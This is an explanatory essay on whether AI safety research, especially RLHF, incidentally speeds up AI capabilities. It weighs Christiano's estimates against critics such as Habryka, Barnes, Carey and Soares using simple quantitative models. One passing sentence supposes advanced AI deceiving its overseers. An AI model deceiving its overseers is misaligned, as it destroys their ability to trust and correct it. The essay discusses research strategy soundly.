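# How much of AI progress comes incidentally from safety research

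## The question and the background it needs

Research meant to make AI safer sometimes also makes it more capable, meaning able to do more across many kinds of task. People who work on AI safety disagree about how much of AI's overall progress has come about this way. The usual reference point is Paul Christiano's essay *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, published on 25 January 2023. Christiano argued that readers should expect such incidental progress to be "a small part of total progress", chiefly because safety researchers are few and are not trying to speed up AI progress, though he granted that the details of a particular case could overturn this expectation.

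Christiano had a stake in the matter. RLHF, short for reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a way of training AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs, and he had led some of the early work on it. Filan (2021), who interviewed him for a podcast, gave his career as a doctorate in learning theory in 2017, then alignment research at OpenAI, where he came to run the language-model alignment team, then the Alignment Research Center. (Alignment is the part of safety research that tries to get AI systems to do what people intend.)

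The timing made the claim contentious. OpenAI had released ChatGPT about two months earlier, and the company highlighted RLHF as crucial to the chatbot's success, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025). Safety researchers who wanted AI development to go slower now saw a famous product using a method that their own colleagues had helped to develop. One published reply to Christiano, *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, warns that small steps taken slightly early can have large effects later, and that an idea obvious to its inventor may not be obvious to anyone else.

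An incidental capability gain is an increase in capability that is a by-product of safety research. Safety researchers often call it a capabilities externality, the term used in the AI Safety Book's *Safety and General Capabilities*. How large these gains look depends partly on what counts as safety research. *When is AI safety research harmful* describes the field broadly, as the study of how to make sure that very powerful AI systems are good for the world. *Safetywashing* (2024), a critique of safety benchmarks, proposes a much narrower definition, limited to research goals that experiments can separate from general capability advances. Under the narrow definition, work that reliably makes models more capable tends not to count as safety research, so incidental gains are small almost by definition. The argument over RLHF only makes sense under a wider definition, which includes any work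 whose main purpose is to reduce harm from AI, especially advanced AI.

### The inputs to AI progress

Training a language model means adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, which takes a lot of computing power. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a large part of the web. All later training is called post-training, which includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, Lambert counts 2.8 million chip-hours of pre-training and 147,000 of reinforcement learning, about 5 per cent as many. Developers have since greatly increased the computing power they use for post-training.

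Algorithms are the methods that turn computing power into a working system. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips. When the Allen Institute for AI revised the post-training of a small open model and left most of the pre-training unchanged, the model's average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48. Part of such a gain comes from better data, and its effect is hard to separate from that of better methods.

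Pre-training data is mostly text that already exists. Post-training needs data that people or other models produce specifically for it, such as example answers and comparisons between answers. Lambert puts serious budgets for this data at $100,000 to $1 million in the years after ChatGPT, more than many academic and open-source groups could afford.

Researchers find the algorithms and run the experiments, working in technical teams of tens to hundreds of people for a leading model. Estimates of the safety field's size usually count full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person's full-time work. How much a group contributes depends on more than headcount. The returns to extra researchers are the percentage by which progress speeds up when the number of researchers rises by one per cent. A safety researcher's relative yield is how much they speed up capabilities progress, as a fraction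 of how much they would speed it up by working on capabilities directly.

Money pays for all of this, and a successful product can attract investment that later buys chips and staff. Research that helps a product succeed may therefore affect capability indirectly as well as directly.

### How RLHF and supervised fine-tuning work

A model that has only been pre-trained continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert gave one such model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplied the right name, then continued with Florida's governor, an internet gambling law and facts about the calendar. A model with full post-training gave the president's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

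Suppose a user writes that they have a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. The model produces two answers. One briskly tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. The other acknowledges the stress and suggests one quick run-through before resting. A person reads both and picks the second. Much of the method's appeal is that this person does not have to write a good answer or explain the choice. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) points out that recognising good behaviour is often easier than demonstrating it.

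Thousands of such choices go into training a second model, the reward model. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, $r$. The standard assumption links the numbers to the choices like this:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

If the gentle answer scores 2 and the brisk answer scores 1, the reward model predicts that people will choose the gentle one about 73 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made.

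The next step is reinforcement learning. The original model writes many answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the original model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model is used so that people don't have to read and score the answers themselves, which would be too slow and expensive.

The reward model is only an approximation of human judgement, and it becomes unreliable on text unlike anything in its training. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

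$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\rho$ the starting model and $\pi$ the model in training. If $\pi$ gives an answer ten times the probability that $\rho$ gave it, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the answer loses about 0.23 points. The penalty does not correct flaws in the human judgements. When Ziegler and colleagues trained models to summarise, the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, possibly because the people comparing summaries treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

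Supervised fine-tuning is simpler than RLHF and uses no reward model. A person writes a good reply to the panicking user, and the model trains on that reply by predicting it piece by piece, as in pre-training. The training examples show only what to do, whereas RLHF also supplies examples of what to avoid. Lambert describes RLHF as needing more computing power, data and time.

In practice developers use both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, using human data from forty contractors. OpenAI first did supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts with written demonstrations, then trained a reward model on 33,000 prompts with rankings of the model's answers, and finally ran reinforcement learning on 31,000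 prompts with no human labels. The relevant comparison for RLHF is therefore usually a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning, and much of the later dispute is about what supervised fine-tuning alone could have achieved.

A newer method, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, keeps the reinforcement-learning step but replaces the reward model with a program that checks whether an answer is correct. The program might run a test suite or compare the answer with a known solution. Lambert's group coined the name in autumn 2024.

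### The early history of RLHF at OpenAI

Learning from human feedback is older than OpenAI. Casper and colleagues trace its roots to revealed preference theory in economics, which infers people's goals from their behaviour, and cite work from 2008 that used human feedback in reinforcement learning. OpenAI and DeepMind's contribution in 2017 was to scale it up.

Christiano dates his first post on the subject to 2015. By his account, most machine-learning researchers at the time, and many alignment researchers, thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations, so they took little interest in the deeper ways such training might fail, for example when an AI's actions are too complicated for a person to judge. He wanted to get a basic version working so that people would start on those problems.

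Paul Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017 and considered a project with simulated feedback. His manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more compelling. The resulting paper was *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). People watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and chose the better clip in each pair. About an hour of this was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. *Learning from human preferences*, OpenAI's own page on the project by Amodei, Christiano and Ray, compares this backflip with one trained on a hand-written formula and calls the latter a lot less elegant.

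Applying RLHF to language took longer. A prototype in mid-2017 used a type of neural network that predates today's language models, and it did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who had joined OpenAI that year, started a larger team in 2018, and its first RLHF project on language models finished in 2019, at least a year later than Christiano had planned. In that project, Ziegler and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, using 5,000 human comparisons to change its writing style and 60,000 to teach it to summarise.

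Irving then left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team. A follow-up paper improved the method enough that it seemed ready for production. Some of the team began applying it to OpenAI's products. Ryan Lowe came to lead this work, which split off into a separate team. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theory. The InstructGPT paper appeared in 2022, with Christiano and Lowe among its primary authors.

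### Four distinctions

People's motives do not settle whether a capability gain is incidental or deliberate. Someone who worries about AI catastrophe but trains a bigger model because it will be more capable is doing deliberate capability work. RLHF is harder to classify. In their introduction, Christiano and colleagues cited concern about misalignment between human values and the objectives of AI systems, but also said that solving the problem would greatly expand the possible impact of reinforcement learning. By the time a separate team was preparing the method for customers, the gain in usefulness was no longer much of a by-product. An analyst's total will therefore depend on the point in RLHF's development at which they stop counting gains as incidental.

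Capability also differs from commercial value. A chatbot that stops insulting its users is easier to sell, though it may solve no more mathematics problems than before. *When is AI safety research harmful* does not distinguish the two. It argues that safety research makes AI do what people want, that this counts as more capability, and that more capability makes deployment more likely. Christiano does distinguish them, arguing that RLHF makes systems more useful but does not appear to increase the capabilities most relevant to risk, and so affects the danger only indirectly. Commercial value can still increase capability later by attracting investment, but that effect needs its own evidence.

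Safety researchers' share of the work on a method differs from how much sooner the method arrives because of them. Suppose they invent a method by themselves that another laboratory would have had four months later. They did all of the work, but their counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without their work, is only four months.

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues that such differences compound. Progress often looks exponential for a while, so a small push early on should become a large one. A commenter objected that compounding changes nothing on an exponential curve, because the time gained is just the time everyone else would have needed to make the same advance. The arithmetic supports this. If capability doubles every year and a discovery raises it by 10 per cent overnight, every later milestone arrives about 50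 days sooner, whether the discovery comes early or late. The same holds for any curve on which the speed of progress depends only on the level already reached. It does not hold if the discovery also changes something else, such as how much investors are willing to spend. The commenter also disputed the word "small", since the "small increase" in the critics' own graph amounted to between a third and a half of the time left before catastrophe.

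Even if safety research contributes only a small share of AI progress, that share could do harm. If each advance brings some risk of disaster, speeding up progress by even a few weeks may matter, and critics argue that accelerations which look negligible for each researcher will add up. That is a fair reply to someone who says their own project is too small to matter, but it is weaker against Christiano's claim, which is already about the total. A large contribution to progress could also be worth accepting if the same work made AI much safer. Christiano also argues that holding such work back creates an overhang, a stock of unused capability in existing systems, so that people underestimate AI for longer and change comes more abruptly when they catch up. Whether he is right about that is a separate question from how large the share is.

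### Why the answer matters

Researchers' views on incidental gains affect which projects they choose. The AI Safety Book advises them to watch how their work affects capabilities and to favour work that advances safety more than capabilities, a policy known as differential technological development. If the incidental gains are large, this policy counts against whole lines of research that make systems more reliable or more obedient. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* ("p doom" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe) goes further and suggests that individuals consider switching to policy work. Christiano fears the opposite error, that the safety community will avoid every problem whose solution would make AI useful and so never learn to put its ideas into practice.

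Publication raises the same issue after the work is finished. Ziegler and colleagues released their training code, a small fine-tuned model and some of the human comparisons. This helps other safety researchers repeat and extend the experiments, but it also helps anyone building a product. A safety team has little reason to withhold such material unless the incidental gains from safety research are large. In that case, it has to weigh the loss to other safety researchers against the months that publishing might save everyone else.

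## The case that the share is small

### Three premises

Besides the small number of safety researchers and their different aims, Christiano gave a third reason for expecting small incidental gains: AI research has diminishing returns to simultaneous effort, so twice as many people working at once do not make progress twice as fast. All three reasons are claims about the field in general.

Suppose one AI researcher in fifty works on safety. If each safety researcher contributed as much to capabilities as other researchers do, they would supply 2 per cent of researchers' total contribution. They probably supply less, because they are looking for something else. Someone who spends a year testing whether models lie may find a trick that makes models better at reasoning, but a colleague who spends that year looking for such tricks should usually find more.

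What diminishing returns add to the argument is less clear. Teams duplicate each other's experiments and compete for the same chips, so an extra researcher adds less than the average existing one. This lowers the counterfactual effect of safety researchers but not their share of the work, because capabilities researchers face the same crowding. Crowding is also uneven. A safety researcher may be the only person studying a question, and an accidental discovery there might contribute more than an extra researcher on a popular problem.

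In a discussion of capabilities externalities, a critic argued to Christiano that safety researchers are unusually willing to look for designs more interesting than "stack more layers", meaning bigger versions of the same network, and cited his own work on human feedback as a prime example. Christiano agreed that safety researchers have many such ideas but thought them mostly irrelevant to progress. He thought the field persistently overrates clever ideas and underrates spending money on larger models. He described RLHF itself as an example of not being clever, since it keeps the large network and optimises it for the thing you care about.

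He agreed that safety-minded people had plausibly sped up AI by correcting that mistake sooner than others would have, especially when OpenAI trained GPT-3. But that was deliberate capability work, so he did not count it as incidental. In the comments on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* he called such acceleration "a way bigger deal" than externalities from safety work. His claim about incidental gains is therefore compatible with the safety community having greatly affected AI progress overall.

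### The argument in 2021

The argument predates ChatGPT. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer thread that Christiano ran on 30 April and 1 May 2021, someone asked him to imagine that, a hundred years on, his research had turned out to be clearly bad for the long-term future, and to say what had happened. He listed five possibilities in roughly descending order of plausibility. The first was that he had crowded out people who would have done better work. The last was that alignment research had significantly hastened catastrophically risky AI, either because developers needed its techniques to build any system with a big impact, or because they expected enough benefit from the techniques to be encouraged.

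He was fairly comfortable with that last risk because he would be only a small part of the effort to push AI forward even if he worked on it full-time, which he was not trying to do. He was a much larger part of the work that people would be sorry to have missed if AI moved faster. This comparison is a better argument than smallness alone, since a tiny harm would still count against him if the good he did were equally tiny.

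The comparison reflected Christiano's general view of side effects. He guessed that about half of all well-intentioned actions make the world worse in hindsight, but he doubted that people often change the world a great deal by accident, because large changes usually take a lot of effort. He thought people who feared large accidental harms were often making a big quantitative error. He made exceptions for people seeking political power and for biosecurity, where making things worse may be easier than making them better.

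His questioner thought AI might be another exception. Building intelligent machines is the sort of project a well-meaning person would start, the questioner reasoned, yet it had a serious chance of being very bad for the world. Similar projects therefore deserve the same suspicion. Beth Barnes replied that safety researchers might contribute more per person than other researchers if they are right about AI where the rest of the field is wrong.

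### A model with three quantities

The AI safety company Conjecture published *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* on 15 February 2023. Christiano answered in the comments that a useful version of the post would need numbers, and he offered a simple model with three of them:

- **A** is the number of researchers working on existential safety (preventing AI from causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction) as a fraction of all AI researchers. He put it at 1 or 10 per cent, depending on how broadly one defines the work, and called this very conservative.
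- **B** is the relative yield of safety researchers who ignore side effects. He guessed 10 per cent.
- **C** is how bad it is to speed up capabilities by a month, compared with how good it is to speed up safety research by a month. He guessed 10.

Multiplying them gives the harm from incidental capability gains as a fraction of the good that safety research does:

$$\frac{\text{harm from capability gains}}{\text{value of safety work}} \approx A \times B \times C$$

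With A at 10 per cent, the safety researchers would add about a tenth of a month's progress each month if they all switched to capabilities, ignoring crowding. With a relative yield of 10 per cent, their safety work adds a hundredth of a month of capabilities progress for each month of safety progress. In the model, a month of faster capabilities is ten times as bad as a month of safety progress is good, so the harm equals a tenth of the benefit. With A at 1 per cent, it equals a hundredth. The harm is therefore 1 to 10 per cent of the value of safety work, which Christiano took to mean that side effects can be worth thinking about.

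If powerful AI arrives a month earlier, the world loses a month of every kind of preparation for it, including work by governments and other institutions. A value of 10 for C corresponds roughly to ten kinds of preparation, each as important as safety research. Christiano thought C had been much lower in the past, when little useful preparation was going on, and expected it to rise as the world adapted to AI. If C rises while A and B stay the same, the same incidental gain would do more harm, and the range he gave in 2023 would become outdated.

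Christiano thought most corrections to the model pointed towards less worry. Setting C at 10 assumes that safety research is only a tenth of everything that helps the world prepare. But the model assumes that only capabilities research brings powerful AI closer, when computing power, experience with products and the growing number of trained people do too. Christiano put the contribution of capabilities research below 30 per cent. Multiplying the original range by 0.3 gives 0.3 to 3 per cent, and his own estimate was about 1 per cent.

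Avoiding the side effects would also slow safety research. Suppose safety researchers gave up every topic that might help capabilities, and this ruled out 30 per cent of their topics. He argued that the loss would exceed 30 per cent, because everyone would crowd into the remaining topics. He guessed that it would be at least two to four times as bad as shrinking the whole field by 30 per cent. This multiplier is only a rough indication, since four times 30 per cent is more than the field's entire output. But even a 30 per cent loss is far more than the 1 per cent it would save.

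Christiano regarded B as the most substantive disagreement. He thought others in the safety community assumed a B of about 100 per cent, or even 1,000 per cent when they considered only good alignment work. The higher figure means that a good alignment researcher might advance capabilities ten times as much by accident as on purpose. This could happen if safety research led people to important ideas that capabilities researchers were neglecting. Before the corrections, a B of 100 per cent gives a harm of 10 to 100 per cent of the value of safety work, and a B of 1,000 per cent gives a harm of one to ten times that value. Christiano accepted that side effects would be worth thinking about in the first case and a major consideration in choosing projects in the second.

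So the two sides could agree on the structure of the model and still reach opposite conclusions, because they disagree about one number in it. Christiano gave no measurement to support his figure of 10 per cent, and the higher figures are his impression of what other people believed. The model itself is not evidence for his figure over theirs.

Christiano also mentioned disagreeing with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had argued that alignment work has to be done in sequence while capabilities work can be done in parallel. If Soares is right, extra staff cannot make up for lost months of alignment research, and C should be higher. Christiano said that Soares had given no real evidence or argument, though Christiano's comment didn't offer any for his own view either.

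### From headcount to the speed of progress

The model compares harm with benefit rather than estimating how much of AI's progress comes from safety research. Another of Christiano's guesses is more useful for that. In what he called a rough argument, he wrote that if 10 per cent of researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about side effects, one should expect them to speed up overall progress by less than 1 per cent. Even an extra 10 per cent of people working on capabilities, he wrote, would probably speed it up by only about 3 per cent, because of crowding and the importance of computing power.

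The calculation that follows uses his figures but is not his. If 10 per cent more researchers make progress 3 per cent faster, the returns to extra researchers, $r$, satisfy

$$1.10^{\,r} = 1.03, \qquad r = \frac{\ln 1.03}{\ln 1.10} \approx 0.31$$

Now treat each safety researcher as a fraction B of a capabilities researcher. If safety staff equal a fraction A of the field, they raise its effective size by A × B, and progress speeds up by

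$$(1 + AB)^{0.31} - 1$$

| Relative yield (B) | Safety staff equal to 1% of the field | Safety staff equal to 10% of the field |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.03% faster | 0.3% faster |
| 100% | 0.3% faster | 3% faster |
| Tenfold | 3% faster | 24% faster |

If safety research speeds up the field by 0.3 per cent, it adds about one extra day of progress a year. A 3 per cent speed-up adds 11 days, and a 24 per cent speed-up adds nearly three months. At 24 per cent, about 19 per cent of all progress would depend on safety research, which few people would call a small share.

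The other cells in the table support Christiano more strongly than his argument required. If safety staff equal 10 per cent of the field, the speed-up stays within his limit of 1 per cent for any relative yield below about a third. Even if the yield is ten times what he assumed, so that safety researchers advance capabilities as much as they would by trying, the speed-up is only 3 per cent. For the share to be large, there must be both a relative yield of ten and a high count of safety researchers, or returns must be well above 0.31. With returns of 0.6, for example, the largest figure in the table rises from 24 to about 52 per cent, but the 0.3 per cent figure rises only to 0.6 per cent. Estimates of headcount and returns exist, and they affect the result more than any refinement of the formula.

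Even with better estimates, the formula would have a weakness, because it treats safety researchers as ordinary capabilities researchers working part-time, who face the same crowding and the same limits on chips. A tenfold yield would more likely come from a few people finding something that other researchers had overlooked, and the returns to adding ordinary staff are a poor guide to the value of such a discovery.

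### Christiano's estimate of his own effect

Christiano later added a footnote to his January 2023 essay with what he called a wild guess about his own influence. He thought his work on RLHF and early language-model training at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 had probably put him among the top 100 people accelerating AI progress, but not the top ten. He guessed that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent during this period and brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer.

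The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is a little over four days. He acknowledged that this was in some sense a big acceleration for one person and that it would be wrong to dismiss it as "not that important", the phrase he had used in the essay about RLHF's commercial effect. He still did not think that bringing a ChatGPT-style awakening forward by a week was a major harm, because little work on reducing AI risk was being done each week in 2018.

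Christiano's guess fits less well with his estimate for the whole field. He put one person's contribution at a few tenths of a per cent, which is about what the table gives for an entire safety community one-tenth the size of the AI field, with a relative yield of 10 per cent. Part of the gap may arise because the AI field was smaller then, so one person could make more difference. Part may come from the language-model training, some of which was arguably deliberate capability work. But the gap also suggests that contributions are very uneven, as one would expect if he ranked between tenth and hundredth in a field of many thousands.

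When yields are uneven, the average is a limited guide to any particular project. An average relative yield of 10 per cent could mean that every project yields 10 per cent, or that 99 projects in 100 add nothing while the hundredth, of the same size, speeds up capabilities ten times as much as its staff would have managed by trying. In the second case, most safety researchers could safely ignore side effects, but the few who could not might have trouble knowing in advance who they were. Christiano's premises are good reasons to expect a typical project to add little to capabilities. They are much weaker evidence about RLHF, which became prominent in this debate because a famous product used it.

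His claim was about the total, and an average is more useful for estimating that. But if rare projects supply most of the total, the estimate depends on whether the average includes them, and a guess based on what typical researchers do will tend to leave them out.

### When a small contribution is worth making

The safety researcher Ryan Carey proposed a model that makes the comparison in Christiano's 2021 answer precise. Each researcher or project contributes an amount $s_i$ to safety and an amount $c_i$ to capabilities. The world's totals are $s$ and $c$. Things go well if $s$ is greater than $c/k$, where the constant $k$ fixes how much safety work a given amount of capabilities work calls for. Nobody knows how much capabilities work it will take to build AI that matches people across the board. Carey spread his beliefs evenly over orders of magnitude, and under that assumption a higher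 ratio of $s$ to $c$ means a better chance of success. A project therefore helps if

$$\frac{s_i}{s} > \frac{c_i}{c}$$

To pass this test, a project has to add a larger fraction to the world's safety work than to its capabilities work. Carey took the example of a world that devotes 3 per cent of its effort to safety. If that world has 3 units of safety work and 97 of capabilities work, a project that contributes one unit of each raises safety work by a third and capabilities work by about 1 per cent, so it easily passes. A project in that world would fail only if more than 97 per cent of its contribution went to capabilities.

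Carey concluded that the typical safety researcher should worry a bit less about helping capabilities and a bit more about how much they add to safety. But he thought some people could plausibly breach the 97 per cent barrier. His examples included researchers drawn to dangerous designs outside the current paradigm, such as self-improving systems, and people who study the causes of AI progress to forecast it, and in doing so show others how to speed it up. He also thought the model could justify worries about OpenAI's large computing experiments and about a safety researcher one day launching a large government AI project.

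Christiano distrusted ratios as a way of ranking projects. Ten units of safety with one unit of capabilities, he argued, is better than one unit of safety with none, though the second project has the purer ratio. He preferred to subtract, taking safety progress and deducting some multiple X of the acceleration. Carey's condition can take the same form:

$$s_i - \frac{s}{c}\,c_i > 0$$

Here X is $s/c$, about 0.03 in Carey's example, so each unit of capabilities work cancels only about a thirtieth of a unit of safety work. This is why the test is so easy to pass.

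One reply to Carey challenged the use of today's ratio. If the world will turn sharply towards safety as the danger approaches, capability gains now bring the danger forward and remove time in which the world would have been doing a lot of safety work. If 30 per cent of effort went to safety by then, X would be about 0.43. The project with one unit of each would still pass, but a project with one unit of safety and ten of capabilities, which passes comfortably at today's 0.03, would fail badly.

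This is a serious problem for anyone who, like Christiano, expects the best safety work to come late. In the comments on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, he answered that faster progress now tends to mean slower progress later. Making AI look a year more advanced today might bring the danger forward by only half a year, because building chips, raising investment and training people also take time. The world would lose a year now and get half a year back later, and the two would cancel out if a later year is worth twice as much as a present one.

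Christiano presented this as an illustration. His best guess was that faster progress had gone from helpful to harmful around the time of GPT-3. A commenter from AI Impacts, a group that studies trends in technology, reported some evidence against the half-year rebate. In a preliminary look at AI and other technologies, the group had found no sign that a large advance changed the percentage rate of progress afterwards. The commenter stressed that the dataset was small and the statistics far from rigorous, so this is only weak evidence. But if the pattern holds, early gains last longer than Christiano assumed and X should be higher.

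The value of safety work is the other uncertain part of the calculation. Christiano's estimate that incidental gains in AI progress offset 1 per cent of this value assumes that a month of safety research is worth a good deal. If the research is only a tenth as useful as he thought, the same gains offset 10 per cent of its value, even though their share of AI progress has not changed. Christiano replied in both 2021 and 2023 that people who believe this have a more basic objection, which is that nobody should do work that does not help, whether or not it speeds anything up.

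That answer is reasonable for a researcher choosing a project, who should avoid useless work anyway, but less so for a funder or laboratory deciding what to support under uncertainty. A useless project with no side effects wastes its budget and its staff's time. If it also speeds up AI, it leaves less time for every other safety team, including those whose work does help. A funder who thinks most safety research has little chance of success can accept that the share is 0.3 per cent and still prefer the projects that add least to it.

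## The case that the share is large

Christiano's critics mostly accept that safety researchers are a small part of the AI field, but they question whether safety research therefore contributes little to AI progress. Some think a few people with better ideas can contribute more than a much larger group. Others think safety work fixes the faults that keep AI products off the market. Nate Soares, whose view Christiano rejected, argues separately that alignment needs years that extra staff cannot replace, so even a small speed-up may do too much harm.

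### Better ideas than the rest of the field

Beth Barnes replied in Christiano's 2021 thread that safety researchers who are right where others are wrong might contribute as much as a much larger part of the field. She thought Christiano sometimes overestimated how obvious things were to other researchers, but granted that his overall point still held.

Barnes argued that a group's headcount is a poor measure of its contribution. How much her reply supports a large share depends on what safety researchers are right about. Someone who correctly expects larger models to keep improving knows where to invest, but correctly expecting advanced AI to deceive its overseers doesn't teach anyone how to build it.

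Christiano's account of GPT-3 fits Barnes's reply quite well. In it, a small group that was right about larger models changed everyone else's direction, though he counted the group's work as deliberate capability work. Conjecture went further in the comments on its own post and argued that the field need not have settled on large, general language models. If so, deliberate work contributed more than Christiano allows, but the incidental contribution is no larger.

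The critic who cited Christiano's work on human feedback made his claim about incidental gains in the comments on *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, which covers a January 2023 interview with OpenAI's chief executive. He thought that some of the most valuable ideas in AI come from safety people, because they are unusually able to picture artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). He added that safety people were still doing most of the work on human feedback. As a possible counterexample, he offered research on world models, in which a system learns to simulate its surroundings, because people outside the safety community seemed to be succeeding there with an unusual approach.

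Christiano replied that scale matters more than cleverness, and that capabilities researchers have plenty of clever ideas too. Conjecture offered chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, as an example of a neglected idea that seemed to matter. Conjecture said that a small group of people around the text-adventure game AI Dungeon knew of the technique for a few years before it spread, and that the delay drastically slowed progress. Christiano thought the delay had almost no effect, because the technique spread at about the time models became good enough to use it, and anyone who wanted AI to solve maths problems would have tried it. If he is right, an early idea helps little until models are large enough to benefit from it, which limits what even very insightful people can add.

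Barnes's premise also changes Christiano's estimate less than it first seems to. More insightful researchers should add more to capabilities both by accident and on purpose, so their relative yield need not be higher. Suppose safety staff are 1 per cent of the field, and each could add ten times as much to capabilities as an ordinary researcher, so that they count as 10 per cent of the field. If their relative yield is still 10 per cent, the earlier formula gives a speed-up of 0.3 per cent instead of 0.03 per cent.

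The share would be large only if work on safety led people to capability ideas they would not have found by looking for them directly. RLHF is the obvious candidate, since Christiano had a safety reason to try a method that most of the field thought impractical.

A follow-up comment in the same thread expressed little concern about safety researchers who go off and work on their own ideas. Its writer thought it was more damaging to seek prestige at leading laboratories by making transformative ideas work, or to try to get the whole field to experiment with more than larger networks. Incidental gains would then depend a good deal on how researchers promote their work, which a headcount also doesn't measure.

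### Faults that keep products off the market

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in reply to Christiano's January 2023 essay that safety researchers had removed an obstacle to selling AI with RLHF. He thought the biggest problem with earlier chatbots had been how hard it was to control what they said, including stopping them from saying controversial things. In his view, RLHF made this much easier than writing out good dialogues for the model to copy would have.

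Christiano's estimate assumes that by-products are roughly in proportion to effort. Habryka's argument implies otherwise, because a few people working on a bottleneck can produce far more value than their number suggests. For example, a company may spend years and a great deal of money on a model it is afraid to release. If a small team fixes the fault, the company can start earning a return on everything it spent.

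There is some evidence that such bottlenecks existed. In *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, the interviewer asked Altman about Google, which she said had told its employees that its own system was too imperfect and could harm the company's reputation. Christiano agreed with the general point in the comments, calling unreliability a major blocker to many applications. He thought that AI systems confidently stating falsehoods was a major roadblock to any deployment by Google. He was disagreeing with a commenter who believed that much research on robustness and honesty had no capability side effects.

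But Christiano disagreed with Habryka about what had held chatbots back. He thought the biggest problem with earlier attempts was that the underlying models were far weaker than GPT-3.5, the model family behind ChatGPT. If he was right, deliberate capability work removed the main bottleneck.

Altman's account suggests that the last obstacle was instead the lack of a good product design. He told the interviewer that outside developers had had access to the model for ChatGPT for about ten months before OpenAI built the product. He had expected one of them to build a chatbot and was surprised when nobody quite did. However, a commenter pointed out that OpenAI had long forbidden most interesting uses of chatbots, so the developers may not have been free to build the kind he expected. If OpenAI made those rules because it feared what the model might say, the rules are evidence for Habryka's view.

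Fixing the fault was also not enough to bring a product to market. Christiano says Anthropic had trained a very similar conversational system well before ChatGPT and deliberately used it for research without publicity, even though it believed that demonstrations would help it raise money. He argued that critics should object to laboratories generating hype for their own advantage, not to safety research that makes products more viable.

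Bottlenecks also make it easy to claim too much credit. Suppose a chatbot needs a large model, a simple interface and acceptable answers, all three, to succeed. The three teams could each claim the whole success, and their claims would add up to 300 per cent. We can avoid this by asking how much longer the product would have taken without each team. *When is AI safety research harmful* gives a reason to expect a short delay in some cases. A firm captures much of the benefit of fixing a fault specific to its product, such as a language model's racist remarks. The more revenue a company misses because of a fault, the more reason it has to pay for a fix, whether or not anyone there worries about AI catastrophe.

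The size of the share also depends on what counts as capability. The commenter who disagreed with Christiano about robustness blamed an alignment team's work on InstructGPT for making ChatGPT arrive much earlier. Yet he also wrote that safety's commercial value has only a very small effect compared with direct work on capabilities. The two claims are consistent because his list of general capabilities includes following clear instructions and being helpful. By his definition, the InstructGPT team advanced capabilities, whereas Christiano would say that it made existing capabilities more useful. The commenter wanted the safety field to adopt an explicit goal of measurably avoiding capability gains, because he did not trust researchers under competitive pressure to judge the trade-off themselves.

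Altman went further than any of them and called work on capabilities and work on alignment "almost the same thing", since progress on each had helped the other. If that were right, it would make little sense to ask what fraction of progress is incidental. A commenter suspected Altman, who runs a company that sells capable systems, of motivated reasoning. Christiano objected that what matters is how safe a system is at a given level of capability, and that reaching that level sooner does not make it safer.

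### Alignment work that takes a fixed number of years

Soares set out his argument about time in *A note about differential technological development*, answering researchers who say their work does good overall because it helps alignment more than it helps capabilities. His toy model supposes that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that people can work on in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people help.

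Now suppose AGI is 26 years away, which is just enough time if work on all four long pieces starts almost immediately. Suppose also that a research project finishes all 900 years of the divisible work, nine-tenths of the total, but brings AGI forward by two years. Failure is then certain, because the long pieces will still be a year short when AGI arrives.

Soares denies the premise that a gain in safety research can make up for lost time. His denial raises C in Christiano's model but does not change the share of progress that comes from safety research. His argument can therefore make even a small share alarming, but it is no reason to think the share is large.

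The toy model fixes the date of AGI, so it exaggerates how sharply a small speed-up matters. In that model, bringing AGI forward by one year would do no harm. If AGI is instead equally likely to arrive at any time between 20 and 30 years from now, and alignment will take 25 years, the chance of finishing in time is 50 per cent. Bringing every possible date forward by a month reduces that chance to about 49.2 per cent, and bringing them forward by four days reduces it by about a tenth of a percentage point. A tenth of a point is a lot if failure means human extinction, but a project that improved the chance of success by more than that would still be worth doing.

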